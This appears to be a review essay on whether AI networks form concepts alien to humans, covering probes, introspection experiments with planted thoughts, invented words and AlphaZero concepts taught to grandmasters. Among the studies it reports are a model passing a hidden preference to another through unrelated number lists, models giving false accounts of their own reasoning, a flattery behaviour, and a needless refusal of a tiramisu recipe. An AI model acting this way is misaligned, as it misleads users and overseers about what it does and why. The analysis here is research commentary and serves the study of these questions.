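A modest explanation for the pendulum network's unfamiliar variables is that a system's state can have many equally good descriptions, so the variables need not reflect an alien understanding of physics. A town's position on a map, for example, takes two numbers, which can be its latitude and longitude or its distances from Paris and Berlin (with a note of which side of the line between them it lies on). Plotting the distances against latitude would show only a loose match, although both descriptions pick out the same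 town. Training rewarded the network for accurate prediction, which did not require keeping angle and speed separate, so a match with the physicists' variables would have been a coincidence. The network's variables also changed with each new start, which suggests that the particular choice was arbitrary.

The network's variables would really differ from the physicists' four variables if they distinguished states that the physicists' variables describe identically, or merged states that the physicists' variables distinguish. To check, a researcher could try to calculate the angles and speeds from the network's four numbers, and those numbers from the angles and speeds. If both calculations work, the two descriptions contain the same information.

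Later work by some of the same researchers supports this. In *Automated Discovery of Continuous Dynamics from Videos* (2024), Kuang Huang, Dong Heon Cho and Boyuan Chen also required the variables to change smoothly as the object moves. This let them extract equations of motion from the variables and read off familiar properties, such as the frequency at which a system swings. How strange the variables look therefore depends partly on the requirements researchers set.

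### Chess concepts that fade in deeper layers

People and networks could differ in which features of a chess position they treat as important. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a network with 270 million weights that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. The network's 18 layers process the position, written as a string of characters, followed by a move.

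Lomasov and his co-authors trained probes to detect six concepts that human players use, including control of the centre, open files and diagonals, and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away. The positions came from a collection that experts had labelled by concept. In layers 2 to 5, the probes detected the concepts with up to about 85 per cent accuracy. By layer 15, their accuracy was typically between 50 and 65 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The researchers conclude that the network first represents the board in a human-like way, and that its representation becomes more alien as it works out its move.

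They also tested the concepts in Chess960, a variant in which the back-row pieces start in random order, so memorized openings are useless. The network plays it much worse, closer to amateur level. The team collected 240 positions from strong players' games, 40 for each concept, and had experts label them. Probes trained on standard chess did worse on these positions. For knight outposts, the accuracy of one kind of probe fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent.

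Lomasov and colleagues describe the overall drop in accuracy as 10 to 20 per cent and take it as evidence that the network relies on memorized patterns. Their detailed results show mostly smaller drops, ranging from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across six concepts and three kinds of probe. Only four of the eighteen drops were larger than ten points. Some of the drop may also come from the probes, because the researchers fitted their weights to standard positions. Probes trained only on Chess960 positions did not do much better, but they had only 40 training examples of each concept.

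A rival explanation for the finding about layers is that the deeper layers still contain the concepts but store them in a form the probes cannot read. A probe that adds up weighted activations misses some very simple encodings. Suppose a network marks a knight outpost by giving two units the same sign. Outposts then produce (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and other positions produce (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No choice of weights and threshold separates the two groups, although a later layer could easily tell them apart.

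Two of the three probes were of this simple kind, and they read only the activations for the move, not those for the board. The third was a small network that read all the tokens. Its accuracy also declined with depth, but this does little to answer the objection because the probe was a poor one. It could have matched the simpler probes by ignoring everything except the move, yet on standard positions it scored 12 to 21 points below them. Since it missed concepts there that the other probes found, its failure to find concepts elsewhere is weak evidence that they are absent.

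Even if the concepts do disappear in later layers, the network may already have used them. A network that used control of the centre to choose a move in layer 8 would not have to keep that information in layer 15, where it has to produce a probability for the move. The high accuracy in early layers is also questionable, because many of the labelled positions illustrate a concept through their best move, and the probes read the activations for that move. If the move takes a pawn from b2 to b4, the move alone strongly suggests the concept "advancing the a, b or c pawn". To check for this, researchers could give each possible move an arbitrary label and see how well a probe learns those labels. If it learns them nearly as well as it learns the concepts, it is probably recognizing moves.

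The study reports no such control, and no interventions. One intervention would be to strengthen the pattern for knight outposts in an early layer. If the network uses that pattern to play, it should then favour moves that put knights on outposts. The claim that better players use concepts less like human ones would also need a comparison between stronger and weaker networks, because the early and late layers of one network are parts of the same player. The study shows that certain simple readouts work less well in later layers, but it is still unknown whether other concepts have replaced the human ones. Other researchers have looked for new concepts in the chess program AlphaZero and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

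### Searching without a name in advance

The chess study tested for six human concepts, so it could only show whether those six were present. According to Pierucci and colleagues, most research on the inside of networks has this limitation. A probe needs labelled examples, so researchers must choose the label in advance. To extract a pattern for flattery, they first write flattering and unflattering replies. Some methods find patterns without labels, but researchers tend to judge these methods by how many of the patterns people can name. Pierucci and his co-authors compare the result to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a vast universe has shown no sign of other civilizations. Networks could hold an enormous variety of representations, yet nearly all those found so far look familiar, perhaps because researchers have mostly looked for familiar ones.

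Failing to find xeno-representations with methods that can't detect them doesn't show whether networks have them. Counting possible properties isn't evidence that they exist either, so the case for xeno-representations depends on what a better search would find.

The proposed search reverses the usual order. Researchers would first look for a structure in the activations that recurs across many prompts and datasets. They would then intervene on it to find out whether it affects what the model does, and only then try to interpret it. A structure is a candidate xeno-representation if it recurs and affects the model's behavior, but every attempt to describe it gives a weak or unstable answer.

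Much of the proposal is about avoiding false alarms. Researchers should compare each intervention with changes of the same size in random directions, and check that the model still writes fluently, so that they don't mistake general damage for a specific effect. They should also compare the altered model with the unaltered one on the same input. When they remove a structure, they should replace it with a justified reference value, because zero activations do not necessarily mean that the representation is absent. Finally, they should find candidates in one set of data and test them on another, using a procedure fixed in advance, because anyone who tries thousands of structures and thousands of possible effects will find some striking pairs by chance.

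They suggest weighing the results by comparing two statistical models. One attributes the changes in behaviour to context and general disturbance, and the other adds an effect specific to the candidate structure. If the data are 20 times as probable under the second model, the ratio, called a Bayes factor, is 20. That would support the claim that the structure affects the AI system's behaviour, but it wouldn't show whether people can understand the structure.

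Pierucci and his co-authors give only hypothetical examples and have not reported a confirmed case. In one example, several of a model's internal states seem unrelated, and nobody can say what they have in common, but replacing one with another makes little difference to what follows. The metamers that image networks treat as equivalent to photographs are similar, but most were specific to one network, and it is unclear whether the equivalence serves any purpose in that network.

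The last criterion is the hardest part of the programme, because people can fail to interpret something for ordinary reasons. A researcher might identify a direction in the activations that is a mixture of three familiar ones, say for legal language, the past tense and numbered lists. The mixture would recur in many contexts and affect the output, but no single description would fit it. Comparisons with random directions would not reveal the mistake, because the mixture does have a specific effect. The researcher would need to check whether changing the three familiar patterns separately produces the same result.

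People may also take a long time to interpret a representation. Someone who examined Nanda's network without knowing trigonometry would have found stable, wave-like activations that were essential to its answers and matched nothing they knew about addition. By the three criteria, the waves would have been good candidates for a representation beyond human concepts until somebody recognized them as cosines. The definition depends on whether an adequate human concept exists, but an experiment can show only that nobody has found one yet. Anyone who claims that a representation lies beyond human concepts therefore has to report how hard people have tried to interpret it, and with what background knowledge.

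### How much of a model's activity can be put into words

Experiments by Gurnee and colleagues offer one way to divide up a model's activity when searching for such methods. They looked for the representations that a model can put into words. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which direction of change in the activations would make the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. They averaged over a thousand prompts so that each direction would reflect a general readiness to produce the token rather than the effect of one particular context.

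Researchers can compare a model's activations with directions that each correspond to a word, and list the words the model is closest to producing. When the model was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its activations matched the direction for "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked in 70 per cent of 50 such problems on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

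The J-space, named after the Jacobian used in the calculation, is the part of the activations that a small number of these directions can reproduce. About 25 directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations. In one experiment, the researchers split a model's representation of a concept, such as a sport, into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part had only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. When they used the inside part to replace one concept with another, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when they used the outside part at the same strength.

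Variance measures how much the activations vary, and a large variation may carry little information or have little effect. The J-space's small share of the variance therefore doesn't show that nine tenths of what happens in a language model is beyond words. The share is also larger than it sounds when measured by length, since a component with 6.5 per cent of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole. More importantly, the J-space contains what the model is ready to say, which is different from what people can describe.

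In another of their experiments, the model read a passage with lines of a fixed width and continued it, breaking its own lines in about the right place. To do this it must keep track of how many characters a line contains, yet no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared there, and changing them changed the model's answer. Line length is a human concept whether or not it appears in the J-space. When Gurnee and his co-authors examined patterns found by a method that needs no labels, those outside the J-space mostly involved low-level syntax and similar bookkeeping.

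Anthropic says that when the J-space was suppressed, Claude still interacted normally but lost its higher-order functions. With the most active directions removed, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text, find an answer in a passage and judge whether a sentence was grammatical. It failed at almost all the problems that required an unspoken intermediate step like "spider". It did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

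This is mildly reassuring about hidden alien concepts, because it suggests that much of the model's flexible reasoning passes through representations with ordinary names. But the method could hardly have shown anything else, because it starts from a list of tokens, most of which are human words or parts of them. The same objection applies to a probe for flattery. A concept with no name would either be missing from the readout or appear as a scatter of loosely related words. Pierucci and his co-authors point out that even a model that tried to report everything about its internal state might have no human word for some of it.

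At some positions, Gurnee and his co-authors cannot make sense of the words at the top of the readout, and they do not know whether this reflects noise, a concept that takes several words to name, or something they have failed to recognize. They have not studied these cases systematically. Researchers looking for xeno-representations could start by checking which of these readouts recur in other texts and whether changing them alters what the model does.

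## What models report about their own concepts

Researchers who can't make sense of a pattern inside a model could ask the model how it sorts things, but its answer would be weak evidence of a different perspective, even if it sounded like a report of one. Chatbots answer such questions fluently. One might reply that it takes in a whole conversation at once, or that it sees words as points in a space with thousands of dimensions.

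### Why asking is not enough

A statement is evidence for a claim only if the speaker would be less likely to make it if the claim were false. If a model would say in nine conversations out of ten that it sees time all at once, whatever went on inside it, the statement is not evidence that it does. Models can draw such statements from the many stories people have written about machines with strange inner lives. People have also written a great deal about examining their own thoughts, and Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that models can learn from this writing to act like introspective agents, whether or not they are.

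Post-training shapes how the assistant speaks of itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) tested whether open models could report thoughts that researchers had planted in their activations. Suppressing an activation pattern involved in refusing requests made the models report planted thoughts much more often. Training models to affirm rather than deny that they have thoughts also increased correct reports. A model's denial that it has its own perspective is therefore no more reliable than a claim to have one.

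Models also give false accounts of simpler things. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 in a sum that it seems to have done another way. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people, too, often invent explanations of their own behaviour without noticing.

Lindsey therefore requires a self-report to be more than accurate. A model may correctly report that it is a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it was trained to. The report must also depend on the state it describes, so that it would change if the state did. This dependence must be internal, because a model that has mentioned bread in every sentence could infer an obsession with bread by rereading its own text. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state. Pushing a model towards the word "love" could make it complete "I am thinking about"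 with "love" even if it represented nothing about its own thinking.

### New words for machine concepts

Even a model that reported its states accurately might have no words for some of its concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. They assume, without trying to prove it, that people and machines categorize the world differently.

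One of their reasons for using new words applies even if the differences between models' concepts and human ones turn out to be small. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume that the unit tracks what they mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that what the unit tracks may differ from the human concept in ways nobody has checked.

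One objection is that a long description in ordinary words could do the same job. Hewitt and his co-authors reply that people could also manage without the word "house", but describing a house every time would be tedious, and nobody could then form words like "houseboat". This is a good reason to coin a word for a complicated concept, but in giving it they concede that existing words can describe the concept. If existing words can't describe a concept, a new word is only a label until somebody learns to use it, which was Cappelen and Dever's difficulty with "gloobish".

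Another objection is that the differences will disappear as models improve. Hewitt and his co-authors expect them to grow, because a system that surpasses people at a task may use concepts that people lack. But the addition networks show that a method can be unfamiliar without involving concepts that people lack.

### Teaching a model one word

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which its later layers process. Training sets the embeddings along with the model's other weights. Researchers can teach a model a new word by adding an embedding for it and training only that embedding. For Mistral 7B, a fairly small open model, this means adjusting 4,096 numbers out of about seven billion.

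Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. For each of seven concepts, they took 700 questions and added a request such as "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for a new word. Each example paired an answer that showed the concept with one that did not. When the concept was a single-sentence answer, for instance, the second answer was Gemma's usual long one. They trained the new word's embedding to make the first kind of answer more likely and the second less likely.

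They then asked Gemma what the word meant. Gemma had seen the word only in requests, never in a definition, and the rest of the model was unchanged. Its answer might still be an invention, so they put the answer in the new word's place and measured whether it had the same effect. They called this plug-in evaluation. The measure was

share of gap closed = (x − b) / (t − b),

where b is the model's usual score, t is the score of the training examples and x is the score with the wording under test. Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples 1.2. With the new word, Gemma's answers averaged 1.9 sentences, so the word closed 41.0 / 41.7, or 98 per cent, of the gap.

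Gemma described each word in two ways, by listing synonyms and by answering a twelve-part questionnaire, which a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed into a single instruction.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
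| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The 83 per cent for long descriptions is impressive, but it doesn't measure self-report alone. The questionnaire also included the request for the kind of answer Gemma was describing, so Gemma's replies often displayed the behaviour they were supposed to describe. When asked about the flattery word, for instance, it praised the questioner's brilliant curiosity. Gemini could have based its instruction on the flattery in these replies rather than on Gemma's description of it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with the word "like". To find out how much the self-description contributed, researchers could have Gemini write another instruction from Gemma's ordinary answers alone and compare the two.

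A description can also score well without being accurate. The training examples of wrong answers were replies with factual mistakes or other flaws, but the condensed description was an instruction to produce random words or strings of characters and avoid complete sentences. It scored 127 per cent because gibberish is more wrong than a plausible mistake.

The 39 per cent for synonyms is an average over the best synonym for each concept, chosen after the results were in. The synonyms that Gemma gave most often closed 25 per cent of the gap. Many of these seem to come from the embedding the researchers used as a starting point. The word for short answers started from the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and Gemma's synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "alone". Starting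 the same word from several different embeddings would show which synonyms appear regardless of the starting point.

A plain English instruction can also produce this kind of behaviour. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method with Mistral 7B. For short answers, a new word closed 95.5 per cent of the gap and an instruction closed 94.8 per cent. For answers suited to schoolchildren, the instruction closed 85.7 per cent and the new word 69.2 per cent. Mistral also described the children's style with invented words, "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily". Park and colleagues think these were probably confused attempts to write the new word itself, which the model had never seen in an answer. If so, they are not names for a machine concept.

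Human instructions should work well here, since people chose the concepts and could already describe them. Two experiments came closer to a machine's own concept. In the earlier paper, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had a Gemma model score its own answers, then trained a new word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When asked for an answer that was extremely good in this new sense, the model wrote replies that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for replies that were "extremely not" good in this sense. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good, it refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest. The difference in scores is small, and the ordinary word "good" might produce one just as large.

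In the later paper, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word on answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. A person could not easily say what such answers have in common. The model produced them 67 per cent of the time when given the new word, compared with 28 per cent when given worked examples instead. Asking a model to describe this word, then checking whether the description can replace it, would be a better test of self-report than asking it to describe flattery.

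### A request for "a lack answer"

In an informal trial, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, and its list included "lack". They saw little connection between the two words, but when they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request reduced the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. They called "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that changes models' behaviour in the same way as another word, although people see no link in meaning between them.

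The effect is large, and not every odd word produces it. "Record", another of Gemma's suggestions for the same concept, left the average at 42.8 sentences. But "text" reduced it to 17.7, so "lack" may be one of many nouns that make the request sound like it calls for a short answer. Testing a few hundred random nouns would show how unusual "lack" is.

To call a synonym machine-only, researchers also have to show that people don't respond to it. Hewitt and colleagues relied on their own sense of the word and reported no test on other people. A person asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing and keep the answer short. Researchers could give volunteers ordinary questions, ask some for "a lack answer" and others for "a record answer", and compare the lengths. If the "lack" group wrote much less, the word would be a synonym that people share with the model but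 had not noticed. The most effective word in the systematic test was "statement", which cut Gemma's answers to 7 sentences, a result few people would find surprising.

It is also doubtful that Gemma was reporting what the new word meant to it. Gemma introduced its synonyms by claiming that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and "lack", "absence" and "void" all follow from that invented meaning. The training may have pushed Gemma towards ideas of absence, and Gemma may have made up the Greek to justify them. Or Gemma may have guessed the meaning of an unfamiliar string and happened on a word that shortens answers. Plug-in evaluation can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures only a word's effect, not why the model chose it.

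### Owls in lists of numbers

Models can also influence one another through text that seems unrelated to the effect. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. Another model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. This could look like a private language in which certain numbers mean "owl".

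The effect generally required both models to have started from the same one. A simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' mathematical argument shows why. Suppose that some of a model's weights affect both its liking for owls and how often it writes the digit 7, and that a small adjustment that raises either of these by one unit changes the other by r units. A teacher that has gained one unit of liking for owls then writes 7s r units more often. When a student with the same starting weights learns to copy this, its liking for owls changes by r × r, which is never negative. If r is −0.3, the teacher writes fewer 7s, but the student's liking for owls still rises by 0.09.

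In a model with different starting weights, liking owls and writing 7s are connected by an unrelated amount, s. Copying the teacher changes how much that model likes owls by r × s, which is as likely to be negative as positive. A long list of numbers contains thousands of such faint patterns. Their effects add up in a student with the same starting weights as the teacher, but largely cancel out in other students.

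The lists pass on a preference for owls only to a model that happens to have the right starting weights. If the lists meant something about owls, a different model that could read that meaning should also pick up the preference, just as anyone who reads English can learn from an essay praising owls. The preference is also one that humans can have.

"Lack" behaves more like a word with a shared meaning, because it affected Gemini as well as Gemma without further training. However, Google built both models, and they may have learned from much of the same text, so a test on models from other developers would be more convincing. Hewitt and colleagues suggest combining the two lines of research by training a new word on material like the number lists. A model might then be able to describe what it was learning from the lists.

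### Planting a thought

To check a model's report about an internal state, researchers need to know what the state is, and the model must not be able to work it out from the text in front of it. In one kind of earlier experiment, researchers computed labels from a model's activations, showed the model some labeled examples, and had it predict the labels of new sentences. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that simple classifiers did at least as well using only the input, before any of the model's layers had processed it, so success did not require self-knowledge. In another version, the labels largely tracked whether a sentence described something unethical. When the researchers broke that connection, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

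Lindsey avoided the problem by planting the state himself. He obtained a pattern for "bread" by recording a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activations as it answered. He counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and identified it correctly. The model also had to report the thought before using the word, so that it could not learn the answer from its own reply.

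Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the most favourable strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. When Lindsey planted a pattern for text in capital letters, the model reported something related to loudness or shouting. In one of the odd failures, the model denied detecting anything after Lindsey planted "ocean", but added that the ocean remained calm.

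A success rate of 20 per cent means little without the rate of false alarms. Lindsey ran 100 trials with nothing planted, and none of the released Claude models reported a thought. The true false-alarm rate is probably below 3 per cent, because a model with that rate would get through 100 trials without a false alarm only about one time in twenty. By contrast, Macar and colleagues found that the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B reported a thought in about 40 per cent of trials with one planted, twice Opus's success rate, but also in 42 per cent of trials without one.

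Lindsey also checked whether planting a thought makes a model say "yes" to anything. He asked unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. But the reports depended heavily on the prompt. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered "yes" 20 per cent of the time with no thought planted and 42 per cent with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies with a thought planted suggested awareness of what the thought was.

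In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated question, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When he had planted the pattern for "bread" in its activations before that point, it tended to accept the word as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the model seems to have drawn on a trace of its earlier state.

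### Noticing that something is odd

Lindsey's study appeared in 2025, and other researchers soon repeated it on models that anyone can download. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the main finding in a 32-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen, and also looked for weaker signs of detection in the probabilities behind the model's answers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, planted 821 concepts in much larger Qwen and Llama models. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported a thought in 4 to 54 per cent of its coherent answers and Llama in 4 to 32 per cent. Neither model gave a false alarm, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

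The models were much worse at naming the thought. Neither named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 75 per cent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. If the models had partly recognized the planted concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "cake" or "butter" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. A planted pattern for "bread" also makes a model more likely to write "bread", which could explain many of the correct answers.

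Their controls also weaken the case for detection. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better layers, with a strong injection, it said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own planted thoughts more often than any of these. A general tendency to say yes therefore explains part of the result, but probably not all of it.

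Macar and colleagues traced how such detection works in Gemma 3 27B. Some features in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept relies mostly on other parts of the network. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's account quite well, since a general detector can respond to a disturbance without indicating its cause.

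The ability also depends on post-training. In checkpoints of OLMo, another open model, it appeared only after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. It was also most reliable in the assistant role. When researchers recast the conversation as a story or gave the speakers names, Gemma started reporting thoughts that nobody had planted. A perspective should persist across personas, so a report that depends on one persona is weak evidence of a perspective.

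Singh and colleagues question whether the models detect changes to their activations or only notice that something is unusual. They added trials in which they injected no concept but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with one. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often classified these as injected thoughts. Even when the models could answer "the prompt was manipulated", they could not reliably tell these trials from those with real injections.

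This is a serious objection to the claim that these models know when somebody has altered their activations, but a weaker one to the claim that they have some access to their own states. A person can feel uneasy without knowing whether coffee or an argument caused it, and Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. They also could not test Claude, because only Anthropic can alter its activations. Lindsey had found that Claude models could copy out a sentence correctly while naming a concept added to their activations for that sentence, so they can distinguish the added concept from the text in at least some conditions.

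### Checking a model's account of a strange category

The concepts in these experiments already had names, so the researchers could check the model's answers. To learn about an unfamiliar concept, they would have to combine planting with substitution. Suppose the model that groups the goat with the crab says both are "latched", meaning that they hold on to whatever they touch first. Researchers could plant the goat-and-crab pattern in a conversation about something else and see whether the model again talks about latching. They should also plant random patterns of the same strength. If the model describes those as latching too, "latched" is a default answer, like "apple" in the earlier experiments.

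If the description passes that check, researchers could suppress the original pattern in a fresh copy of the model, give it the description, and have it sort animals it has not yet sorted. Success would show that the description contains enough information about the category to reproduce the model's choices. Researchers could then give an unrelated model the same task. If it failed where the copy succeeded, the description might be working like the number lists, through associations specific to one family of models.

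People should get the same description and the same animals. If they sort the animals as the model does, they have learned the category, even if it looked odd at first. If several unrelated models can use the description and people can't, "latched" would be a much stronger candidate than "lack" for a machine-only synonym, and the models would share a distinction that human readers of the description had missed. If neither people nor other models can use the description, that would count against the model's account of its category but not against the category itself.

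## Whether people can learn what a machine knows

On 10 March 2016, in Seoul, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that some expert onlookers took for an operator's mistake. They were playing Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. The move, the 37th of the game, was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of DeepMind, who was there, explaining that players learn from a young age to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth line and went on to win the game.

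AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. That makes the move very unusual, but people may still be able to understand the idea behind it. In DeepMind's London office, the colleague narrating the match paused, then tried to explain the move, and people in the room discussed AlphaGo's plan for an hour or two. Silver says that people now consider the move reasonable. Players already knew the shoulder hit but lacked a reason to try it on the fifth line.

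If experts lack an idea, study examples of a machine using it, and then apply it correctly in positions they have never seen, the idea was new to them but within their reach. If they fail, the idea may be beyond human reach, or the examples may have been poor or the time too short. Few people would understand calculus after seeing a dozen solved problems, even though people can learn it.

### Finding an idea inside AlphaZero

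AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could read many human chess concepts from its activations. The same researchers also searched for patterns without using labels and found some recognizable ones, such as which squares the opponent's pieces can reach. However, Press and Golubev (2026) note in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* that most of the patterns in later layers remain uninterpreted.

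Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to chess grandmasters. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many continuations. The researchers took a strong continuation and some weaker ones from the same position, and recorded the network's activations along each. They then looked for a concept vector, a list of weights for the activations that gives the strong continuation a higher weighted total than the weaker ones.

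Many lists of weights would do this, so the method picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Suppose the activations are (5, 2, 4) in the strong line and (1, 2, 3) in a weaker one, and the two totals must differ by at least 1. A weight of 0.25 on the first activation is enough, whereas the third activation would need a weight of 1, so the method leaves the third weight at zero. In a large network this produces a sparse vector, which has nonzero weights for only a few activations.

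A vector found this way may reflect a coincidence in the few lines it came from. To check, Schut and colleagues tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from examples. They trained it to copy the later version's moves in positions where the concept was prominent, then gave it other positions with the same concept. If its moves didn't come to match the later version's more often, they discarded the concept.

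This is a sensible way to remove noise, but it is weak evidence that people could learn the concept, because the student had the same design as its teacher and shared part of its training. In the experiments with number lists, a preference for owls passed between models that had started from the same weights, even though nobody else could have detected that preference in the numbers.

The researchers also wanted concepts that people did not already have. They ran positions from human games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and extracted the main patterns of activation from each collection. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector v from each set of patterns. If v_H is the best reconstruction from the human games and v_A the best from AlphaZero's, the novelty score is

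‖v − v_H‖² − ‖v − v_A‖²,

where the double bars stand for the length of what the reconstruction missed. If the squared error is 0.40 with the human games and 0.15 with AlphaZero's, the score is 0.25. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than human games do.

But the score measures what people have played, which may differ from what they know. Grandmasters might understand an idea but avoid it because they think it is unsound, or because their opponents never allow it. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), describes the extracted concepts as "machine-unique knowledge". The novelty score alone can't support such a strong description, which also needs evidence that experts fail to find the moves before anyone teaches them.

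### Four grandmasters and 104 puzzles

Four grandmasters each attempted a set of puzzles, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. They had to work out each concept from the examples. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Each stage had four puzzles per concept, so three players attempted 12 puzzles before seeing the solutions and 12 after, and the fourth attempted 16 before and 16 after.

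| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

Everyone improved, but the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after. If all the puzzles were equally hard and nobody had learned anything, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4 per cent of the time.

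Much of that result depends on the first player, who may have been unlucky at the start. Someone with a one-in-four chance of solving each puzzle would miss all 12 about 3 per cent of the time. That person would then probably do better on the next set without any lesson. The other three players went from solving 13 of 40 puzzles to 19 of 40, and chance alone would produce a change that large about a quarter of the time.

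The study had no control group. The grandmasters might have improved because they had got used to the puzzles, or had noticed that the answer was usually a move they would normally reject. The second set may also have been easier than the first, and with so few puzzles, one or two easy ones would affect the result. Researchers could address both problems by giving half of the players the two sets in the opposite order, and by showing some players AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles about unrelated concepts. If those players improved just as much, the solutions would have taught them something more general than the concept.

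The study tested whether grandmasters could learn AlphaZero's way of sorting positions, so it was right to score them by whether they predicted its move in new positions. The scores probably understate how well the grandmasters played, because another move might be just as good. A player could also find AlphaZero's move for a different reason, and so pass without learning how it sorts positions.

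In one puzzle, White moves a bishop to g5 on move nine to provoke Black into creating a weakness. Only because of that weakness can White later sacrifice the queen, the strongest piece on the board, and get enough in return. A player who looks only for an immediate benefit from the bishop move won't find one.

Chess teachers have a name for every part of this plan. If the puzzle is typical, AlphaZero's new concepts may be unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas, or familiar ideas with unusual weight on the distant future. They would not be wholly foreign to human thought, but they would still be concepts, and AlphaZero could still weigh positions differently from people.

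### What changed in Go

Go players have had much longer to learn from machines than the four grandmasters had. *Computers and chess masters* summarizes a study by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. Decision quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it levelled off about two points higher than before the program. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

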